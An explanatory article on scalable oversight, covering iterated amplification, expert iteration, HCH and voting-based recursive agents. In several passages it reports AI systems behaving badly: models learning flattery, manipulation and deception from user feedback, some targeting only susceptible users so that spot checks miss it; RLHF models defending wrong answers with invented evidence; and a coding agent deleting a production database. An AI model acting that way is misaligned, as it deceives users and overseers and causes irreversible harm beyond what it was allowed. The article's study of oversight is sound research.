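# Task decomposition and iterated amplification: extending what AI systems can do under limited human oversight

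## What happens when people can no longer check an AI system's work?

Task decomposition and iterated amplification are methods for supervising AI systems on work that a person cannot check directly. Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose results help someone do or judge the whole. Iterated amplification means repeatedly training a model to imitate a team of one person and copies of that model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), researchers at OpenAI, set out iterated amplification as a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Both ideas belong to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research on how people can supervise work they could not judge unaided.

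Modern AI models learn their behaviour from examples and scores, rather than following rules that developers write out. If the examples or scores are wrong, the model's behaviour can go wrong too.

### Where the training signal comes from

A training signal is a label, demonstration or reward that shows a model which behaviour is better. Textbook machine learning tends to take this signal as given and focus on how to learn from it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice the signal needs a source. The overseer is whoever supplies it, which may be a person working alone or with AI help.

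A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. It gains a great deal of knowledge but little ability to apply it on request. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are good answers that people have written to prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those answers more probable.

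The next step is usually to collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and marks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The main model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model does the scoring after the first choices are collected, a limited number of human choices can guide a very large number of training steps.

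For some tasks, a computer can score an AI system's work without a person. It can run a program against its tests or compare a sum with the known answer, and the result serves as a verifiable reward in training. Developers now rely heavily on these rewards. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that teams working on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks step by step with tools) often skip preference tuning.

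*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe published by Amazon, combines all of these signals. The team began with about nine million demonstrations, then used automatically checked rewards for mathematics and code, and finished with RLHF. They ordered the stages largely by how easily a model can earn each reward without doing what the developers intended, and RLHF came last because its preference-based reward was the easiest to exploit in this way. They commissioned no new human annotation, and several of their public datasets contain answers written by other language models, so the human signal in such a pipeline is mostly indirect.

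### Tasks with no good signal

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by who or what can supply the training signal. In the game of Go, an algorithm can supply it by using the rules to determine who won. A person can label what a photograph shows, though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. Designing a city's transit system is harder because one person can't produce an excellent design or understand enough of a proposed one to judge it well.

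A developer could train a model to compare two transit designs by having it imitate human judgements, but these may be far from the best possible. The model could instead learn to predict how each system turns out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues wrote that there was no way to train a model to do such tasks much better than a human does.

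This sorting is crude, because one piece of work can fall into all three categories. An algorithm can check whether a program passes its tests, and a person can judge whether its menus are pleasant to use, but neither may be able to tell whether it will keep a large computer network secure for the next five years.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since given a more pessimistic account of the hardest tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, without being able to define one. The dangerous ones are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The 2018 paper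 describes a missing training signal, which developers can at least notice. Flawed judgement still provides a signal. A committee asked which of two transit designs is better will give an answer that a developer can train on, and if the answer is wrong, nothing in the training process will reveal it.

### Why a convenient proxy fails

When developers cannot measure what they care about, they measure something that tends to go along with it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to record and plausibly related to long-term benefit. They warned that a system trained hard to maximise satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

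OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then began rolling it back four days after the rollout started. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward was one of several changes that together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

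Using the thumbs data was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong. Among ordinary answers, the ones people like are mostly the better ones, so at first the proxy and the goal rise together. But training keeps searching for higher-scoring answers, and some of the highest-scoring ones score well for the wrong reason. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by optimising against one reward model and grading the results with a better one. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the learned reward can keep rising while true preference levels off and eventually falls. The same thing happens without further training if a developer generates many answers and keeps whichever the reward model scores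 highest.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested the 2018 warning about manipulation more directly by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Results from simulated users don't show how often this happens in real products, but they do show that a spot check could easily miss it. Someone who examined the conversations of 50 users picked at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the susceptible users.

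### What bounds human oversight

Bounded human oversight is supervision by people whose time, attention and competence stay fixed while the system they supervise becomes more capable. Shortages of time, attention and competence are different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In software, at least, the first limit on checking AI work is reviewers' time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic cautions that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to check those lines. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm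 human oversight long before experts can no longer understand it. They found that in public code from 224 organisations, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors between early 2024 and mid-2026 was 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Where there was no sign of AI use, the share of changes that got a formal human review barely moved from about 80%. Wordier code could account for part of the drop in comments, but the figures still don't look encouraging.

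Reading speed is a separate limit on how much work a person can check. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, or about 14,000 words an hour. The demonstrations in the Amazon recipe contain 27 billion tokens (word fragments) of answers for the model to learn from. Assuming three words for every four tokens, one person would need around 700 working years to read them.

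*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers when they have too little time to check them. Evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes at least 15 minutes to read at Brysbaert's rate. A small language model chose an answer and argued for it. After the model was trained by RLHF with a reward model built for this task, evaluators approved its answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence.

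More time would probably have fixed this, because the correct answers in that experiment came from people who read without a time limit. But more time does not always fix a lack of understanding. Nineteenth-century physicists had decades to think about the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled, and most of them believed in it. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that a whole field of experts can be wrong. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but the worry is about tasks where nobody can safely run such an experiment, such as deciding whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy. Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

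Finally, people respond slowly. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, in which an average reader gets through about 36 words. According to the founder, as reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command did it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Even an expert supervisor can't stop an action they learn about only after it is over, so a person has to approve fast and irreversible actions beforehand or restrict what the system can do. Approving every action is tedious, and people stop doing it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on a study by Anthropic,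 says new users of its coding agent automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

### Getting more from a system that people still supervise

One response is to split the work. In OpenAI's example, a person who cannot oversee the whole defence of a computer network can consider separately attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Dividing these further leads to questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. A second response is to run many copies of a trained model at once, each much faster than a person, so that a supervisor can get the results of long deliberation within minutes. A third is distillation, which trains a new model to produce the same results directly, without the slow, elaborate process. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) combines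 all three and repeats the cycle, using each new model as the assistant in the next round.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, describes a spectrum of training methods that helps explain why developers might not just set a goal and let training find a way to reach it. At one end, a developer rewards a system for the eventual consequences of its actions. This can produce strategies no human would have thought of, but the system may also pursue a proxy very effectively. At the other end, the system imitates what a human expert would do, or a person rewards each step for looking reasonable. Such a system stays close to known human behaviour, which reduces the risk without removing it, because people make mistakes and deceive each other, and a good imitation may include that. Staying close to human behaviour also limits what the system can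 do. Imitation alone, for example, wouldn't produce a better transit system than the ones people already design.

Developers cannot resolve this conflict by choosing the safer approach, because a cautious method that yields weaker systems will lose out to a less cautious one and then protect very few people. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes Christiano's aim as a system that costs no more to run than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it leaves open whether the training would be affordable. Developers now combine the two approaches, training systems first by imitation and then with rewards, so the conflict arises within a single training run.

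Amplification is meant to raise the level of a system's work while keeping the human standard. The model imitates a person who has capable help, then a person with better help. But a method can appear to succeed just because people are supervising less. This also increases what a system produces per hour of supervision, as programmers who automatically approve every action have found. Each method should therefore be judged both on how much a system can achieve per hour of human judgement and on whether that judgement still determines what the system does.

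## How does iterated distillation and amplification work?

IDA takes its training loop from programs that learned to play board games. A program can choose a move by search, which means trying out possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. Search is slow but often finds good moves. A neural network can choose a move quickly, without searching, but the move is often poor. In 2017 two groups of researchers published ways to make search and a neural network improve each other.

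### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a method called expert iteration. The expert is a search algorithm and the apprentice is a neural network. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert selects moves by searching from each position. A new apprentice then trains on these moves until it can predict the expert's selections without searching. The expert uses the new apprentice's predictions to decide which moves to examine first, which makes its search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

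They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Their basic search ran 10,000 simulated games for every move. A network trained to imitate it became about as strong, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they added this network to the search, the combination beat the basic search in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulations in the basic search gave a win rate of only 56%, so the improvement far outweighed the lost time. Their final program, which started with no knowledge of strategy, beat MoHex 1.0, the most recent champion program that was publicly available.

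DeepMind used nearly the same loop for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, whose network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. During training, a search of 1,600 simulations chose each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The network then learned to match both the search's choices and the result of the game, by minimising

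(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. Here v is the network's forecast and z is the actual result, so the first term punishes bad forecasts. The second term punishes the network when its move probabilities, p, differ from those the search settled on, π. According to Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, each cycle improved the program by only a small amount. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

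After a longer run of 40 days, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. In IDA's terms, the search is the amplification and training the network to imitate it is the distillation, so distillation lost much of the program's playing strength. Repeating the two steps still worked because each new search started from a better network than the last.

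### Removing the score

The rules of Hex and Go determine who won, so a network that has learned something false about the game will eventually lose because of it. Christiano and colleagues kept the training loop but replaced the search with a person who splits a question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines the answers. Their method has no external score, so this process alone defines what a good answer is.

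In the earlier example of choosing between two transit systems, a person might ask separately about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. The answers might show that one design saves commuters more time, while the other costs less and serves a poor suburb better. In IDA, the person who combines these answers decides how much each of these differences matters. The model learns to predict the combined answer, so it should pick up the person's value judgements along with the facts.

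Capability amplification is Christiano's term for using a weak system many times to make a stronger one. In one of his examples, an assistant can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but it can explain how to measure solubility and state that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for these facts separately can answer the original question. The stronger system may be far too slow for everyday use, so distillation has to follow.

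Christiano describes how far this could go in terms of policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. One policy is reachable from another if a chain of policies that developers can train connects them, with each policy no better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, every policy a developer could train would be reachable from a policy that does nothing.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the parallel with Go. In the discussion below it, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Even a game between two players who move at random ends with a winner, which gives the network a true result to learn from, while copies of a model that know nothing about transit have no such result to correct them.

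The analogy to AlphaGo Zero is also weak because capability is only part of what IDA needs to improve safely. AlexMennen (2018) observes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people usually measure success at Go on a single axis, which is how well the program plays. An assistant could become more capable without becoming any more inclined to do what its user wants, so IDA also depends on the separate claim that each round preserves the model's good intentions.

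### One person, one model and many copies

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model in training X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H and several copies of X working together on one question.

In their version, H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion, Q₁, which X answers with A₁. H reads that answer before writing the next subquestion, so a surprising answer can change what H asks next. After a fixed number of subquestions, k, H writes the final answer, A.

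*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses a personal assistant as its example. H might ask one copy of the model to find a time for a weekly meeting, another to choose the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget. This example assumes that the first model is already almost as capable as a person, but the 2018 method does not. X's first answers are random and don't help H, but H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. X can then help with slightly harder questions, and H gradually spends less effort on answering and more on coordinating.

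A person could not do this for every question that X needs to train on. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to predict what H would do. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the computer stores a transcript of each one: (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H′ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
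3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. This is amplification, and it produces a large set of questions paired with answers.
4. X trains on those pairs, learning to go straight from Q to A without any subquestions. This is distillation.

H′ has an easier task than X because it only has to learn how H breaks up a question and combines the answers, while X answers the subquestions. It should therefore need many fewer examples. But H has to keep providing new transcripts throughout training, because X's answers change as it improves and H′ has to handle kinds of answers it has not seen before.

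In the 2018 method, amplification and distillation run continuously rather than in the separate rounds that diagrams of IDA usually show. X is always learning from a team that contains a recent version of itself. In a comment included in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano says that iteration should take exactly as long as ordinary training. A teacher that changes with every update could make training unstable, so the 2018 method answers subquestions with an average of X's recent versions.

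The method also allows H to work on material too large for one person to read. If the question is about the risks in a hundred-page design, H can split the question without reading the whole document and look up small parts when necessary. X can process the whole document once and then answer many questions about it, which sped up training roughly tenfold.

### A worked example

One of the experiments used permutations, which are reshufflings of a set. A permutation can be pictured as 64 numbered lockers, each containing a slip of paper with a locker number on it, where every number appears on exactly one slip. The number on the slip in locker x is σ(x). Then σ²(x) is the number on the slip in locker σ(x), and σ¹³(x) is the number on the 13th slip someone reads if they start at locker x and always go next to the locker named on the slip.

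H can read any single slip. The aim is to train X to take in all 64 slips and give the number at the end of a long trail directly. H splits a trail in half, using these two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

The second rule is for odd numbers, which leave one step over. Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1:

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

H first asks X where six steps from locker x lead. Suppose X answers 40. H then asks where six steps from locker 40 lead, and X answers 9. H reads the slip in locker 9 and gives its number as the final answer. In the experiments, the facts H looked up this way were always correct.

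Suppose X is right about six-step trails 98% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The final answer is right when both of X's answers are right, which happens 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% of the time. (Two wrong answers could also cancel out, but rarely.) That is slightly worse than X does on six steps, but far better than an untrained model guessing at random on thirteen steps, which would be right one time in 64. These answers are therefore good data for training X to answer thirteen-step questions directly.

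Once X can answer 13-step questions, the same team can answer 27-step questions by asking X to follow two 13-step trails and looking up one more slip. The number of steps the team can handle roughly doubles at each level. H can handle two or three steps without X, and the later levels cover 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63 steps.

If X stayed at 98% accuracy on six steps and copied its teacher perfectly at every later level, errors would build up, and it would be right 96% of the time on thirteen steps, 92% on 27 and 85% on 54. But X keeps practising the shorter trails while it learns the longer ones. If its accuracy on six steps rises to 99.9%, the team's accuracy on thirteen rises to 99.8%. In the 2018 results, the team was always more accurate than X alone at the same level, and slightly less accurate than X at the level below. Consistent errors are a bigger problem, because if X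 always gets the same six-step trail wrong, the team will give wrong answers to longer questions that depend on it, and X will then train on those answers.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* gives a condition for progress. If amplification adds *a* to a system's ability and distillation then loses *d*, a round is only worth doing when *a* is greater than *d*. Anthony and colleagues had made a similar point about expert iteration, where the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice can match it. Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification doesn't have to be efficient, because even a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy gives the model being trained something to learn from. That's true, but a 10% gain leaves little room for losses in distillation.

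### What the process is supposed to converge to

If the rounds are written separately, IDA is a short recursion:

Xₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ))

H stays the same, and only the assistant improves. Suppose X₀ is useless and H consults two copies of the model in each round. X₁ imitates one person working alone. X₂ imitates a person with two assistants, each doing what that person would do alone, so it imitates three people. X₃ imitates seven. As a commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* worked out, Xₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is more than a million after 20 rounds. Each round involves only H and two copies of the latest model, so nobody has to assemble this group.

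*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares this to an ordinary recursive algorithm, which needs a base case it can solve immediately and a recursive step that turns a harder problem into easier ones. To multiply 384 by 19, someone can split the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and continue until only single digits and multiplications by 10 remain. For some problems, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the problem. IDA avoids working through all of them by training the model to solve each level directly before moving up to the next.

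The same example shows how distillation can fail. Evans and colleagues note that a small, standard neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even when it trains on correct answers. IDA makes the task harder because the network has to learn from its own answers. More generally, no model can always compress an exponentially large calculation into a single step. A developer can accept an approximation, as DeepMind did for Go, or use the slower team whenever the fast model is likely to be wrong.

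*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the ideal result of perfect distillation and unlimited rounds. Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the abbreviation is recursive, like the process. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

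One reader asked how this could ever produce an answer. It can if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into simpler ones, so that every chain of questions eventually ends. If he passed every question on unchanged, nobody would do any work and there would be no answer.

The definition also doesn't always determine a single answer. Suppose Hugh always asks the machine the question he was asked and repeats its reply. Whether the machine says 5 or 6, Hugh says the same, so the machine has imitated him perfectly. Another reader suggested a more worrying case, in which the machine gives an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH can have more than one solution when the questions don't lead down to simpler ones. He thought developers would have to work to rule out a bad solution, and shouldn't count on a training method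 to avoid it by luck.

Real systems can only approximate HCH. In one approximation, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm's predictions. In another, a reinforcement learning algorithm is rewarded for answers that a person rates highly, and the algorithm helps the person rate them. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm it is built on. Christiano's intuition was that the second could probably match its algorithm's abilities and the first probably couldn't. The 2018 experiments used something close to the first.

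A reader asked Christiano to imagine a limited version of this process, with ten levels of people who each have one day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other references to earlier work, but said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether people can split hard thinking into day-long pieces, which extra computation wouldn't settle.

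### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems from computer science, using a separate model for each. They replaced the human with a short program that split the problem.

| Task | Question for X | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do k steps from x lead? | Two trails of half the length, plus one lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
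| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable, which is defined using other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two values it uses, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links are there between x and y? | Ask for the first stop on the way, ask how far y is from there, then add one | 24,000 |
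| Wildcard search | What is the total of all table entries that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

Each task began at size 8, for example with 8 lockers, and grew to size 64. The size went up by one whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

In the shortest-path task, one of the questions does not get simpler. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the program asks X that same question. It then gets a second suggestion by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are neighbours of x, it asks X how far each is from y and keeps the closer one. This resembles the circular questions that can give HCH several solutions, except that the program can look up which points are connected. In this task at least, comparing suggestions and checking a few facts was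 enough to lead X towards correct answers.

Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trained on correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the training answers first. Each answer required between three and ten calls to both models, though using each answer about ten times reduced the computation needed. OpenAI said it aimed to match supervised learning with less information and had not expected to beat it.

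Amplification needed far less outside help than supervised learning. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that stood in for a person, whereas supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples. At one item a minute, a person working full time would take ten weeks to answer 24,000 calls and more than 80 years to label ten million examples. X still needed a huge number of training answers, but H′ and X produced them.

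This comparison is slightly artificial, since a computer can produce correct answers to these problems with very little computation. Christiano and colleagues argue that the saving should carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a problem with X's help is easier than solving it without X. They also expect realistic tasks to require many more examples of splitting, and perhaps a high-quality language model to serve as H′. Needing such a model was a serious obstacle in 2018 but is much less of one now.

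### What the experiments left untested

The biggest simplification was that a program, rather than a person, split the questions. For permutations, the right way to split a question takes one line of algebra, and the program applied it consistently and without mistakes. Nobody has a rule like that for transit systems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would split them. OpenAI said in 2018 that it planned to use real people later.

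The researchers also chose problems with known answers, so they could easily measure X's accuracy. IDA is meant for tasks where nobody can do that. If X had settled on consistent but wrong answers, the researchers would have noticed immediately, but a developer using IDA to plan a transit system might not.

X learned by imitating the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, X would instead learn by maximising reward from a model trained on the team's judgements. This would bring back the risk that X finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons. The team would be harder to fool than an unaided person, but the experiments didn't test this.

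Finally, someone has to choose which questions X practises on. These must include the questions users care about and every subquestion that might come up in answering them, because X can't help with a kind of question it has never learned to answer. For permutations, the team simply made short trails as common in training as long ones. A developer training X to compare transit designs would have to cover interest rates, construction noise, bus delays and many other subjects, each with its own subquestions.

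On five small problems, with a correct rule for splitting them and reliable facts to look up, the model learned from a team of its own copies, with no outside score, and did not gradually start producing nonsense. This result is still useful because it was reasonable to worry before the experiments that it would.

### What came next

Christiano and Shlegeris released their code with a warning not to expect it to run. Other researchers later got it working, and one of them began adding mistakes to the overseer's decisions to find out whether IDA reduces or multiplies them. In early tests with a tiny model on easy problems, X became more reliable than the team teaching it. This is possible because random mistakes don't form a pattern that a model can learn. The researcher also planned to study the effect under reinforcement learning, but left the field in 2020 and published the project unfinished.

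Evans and colleagues proposed three larger projects in 2019. The first would apply IDA to high-school mathematics, with problems written partly in ordinary language. To find the slope of a complicated function at a given point, for example, a model could simplify the function, differentiate it, and evaluate the derivative at that point. The second would train models on the internal steps of conventional computer programs. The third would let a model spend more computation on harder questions, which could help when distillation is imperfect. In each project, a single model would split problems in many different ways, whereas each model in the 2018 experiments split problems only into smaller ones of much the same kind.

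They were not working on any of these projects themselves, but hoped that others would. At the time, they knew of only one paper that had implemented IDA, the one from 2018, and of no published research that had tried it on natural-language tasks. Ought, a non-profit research group, and OpenAI had run preliminary experiments with people in place of the models. OpenAI later used human feedback and task decomposition to train models to summarise whole books.

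Researchers still treat iterated amplification as one of the main proposals for supervising very capable systems, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists it among them. But papers that use the terms "distillation" and "amplification" don't always use this method. *SAGE-32B* (2026), for example, describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a model learns from five million examples of a stronger model using software tools. This is ordinary distillation from a better teacher, whereas in IDA no better teacher exists at the start, so a person has to build one out of copies of the student.

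Evans and colleagues also suggested using amplification after training. AlphaGo Zero still searches when it plays a serious match, and a question-answering model could likewise split a hard problem into several calls to itself instead of relying on its first answer. A model that can already follow instructions needs no further training to do this.

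## How much more can language models do when they split a task?

A recursive agent is a language model that hands parts of a task to copies of itself. Most people who build these agents want more capable software and aren't particularly interested in oversight. Their results are still useful here because many of the experiments use the same model throughout and change only how calls to it are arranged, which shows how much splitting a task adds by itself.

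### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model completes a task of s steps with probability pˢ. At 99% per step, its chance of success is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and about 0.004% for a thousand. Even cutting the error rate to a tenth only allows tasks ten times as long at the same chance of success.

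In an early test, EleutherAI, an open research group, looked for evidence for factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or models can do hard thinking as many small, mostly independent pieces of work. The group had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, evaluate nested sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. GPT-3 got 15% of the simplest sums right when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 66% when they also showed each intermediate step. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 2% and 17%. Padding the answer-only version with blank spaces gave the model as much computation before answering but made its results slightly worse, so the benefit came from the written steps and not from the extra computation.

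If each level of nesting had added the same risk of error as the first, accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 44% and then to 29%. It fell faster because the steps also became harder. The share of outputs with missing steps or unbalanced brackets rose from under 5% to 46%. GPT-3 also stayed close to random guessing on multiple-choice word problems, where it first had to work out which calculation the question required. Current models solve nested sums like these easily, but a fixed error rate per step still limits the length of the tasks they can finish.

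### A million steps without an error

Making the steps smaller is not enough to prevent mistakes in a long task, because it also increases the number of steps, so the system needs a way to catch mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system called MAKER that catches them by voting.

Researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, says in its plain-language account *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models in an earlier study by Apple failed completely beyond about eight disks. The eight-disk puzzle takes only 255 moves.

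In MAKER, each call to the model makes one move. The call receives the rules, the previous move and the current position, but not the reasoning behind earlier moves, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several calls attempt the same move, and the system accepts the first answer that gets k votes ahead of every other. It also discards any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and tries again.

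To see what voting achieves, suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The swapped sequence has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and the chance of getting all s steps right is

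P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

When k is 1, there is no real vote and the formula reduces to pˢ. Meyerson and colleagues estimated an error rate of 0.0022 per move for gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. On the 20-disk puzzle, that gives:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a given move goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 450 | about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰³ |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
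| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 99% |

With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. Most moves needed about three votes, so the run took more than three million calls and cost an estimated $3,500.

The computation this method needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. If a task becomes ten times longer, the chance of an error at each step has to fall to a tenth to keep the overall risk the same. Each extra vote in the required lead divides that chance by p/(1 − p), which is about 450 here, so a task 450 times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total computation grows as s ln s.

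Giving each call several moves is a different matter. If a call makes m moves, two responses count as votes for the same answer only when all m moves match, and a response is entirely right with probability pᵐ. With c as the cost of generating one move, the total cost is roughly

c · s · k / (pᵐ⁻¹ (2p − 1))

The factor 1/pᵐ⁻¹ grows exponentially with m. At MAKER's error rate, it is only 1.02 for ten moves per call, but about 9 for a thousand and about 60,000 for five thousand. By this formula, a model this accurate doesn't need to be limited to one move per call. At an error rate of 10%, ten moves per call would multiply the cost by about 2.6.

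These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, and a few weren't. One move took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and several responses mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one and so proposed the same illegal move. Once a mistake like this is common enough, voting makes it more likely to be chosen. If p were 0.4 for some step, requiring a lead of three would lower the chance of getting that step right from 40% to 23%. Discarding suspect responses helped, because the model was wrong about 10% of the time when it wrote more than about 700 tokens, compared with roughly one time in a thousand for shorter responses. But a concise, confident mistake that most copies share would escape this filter and win the vote.

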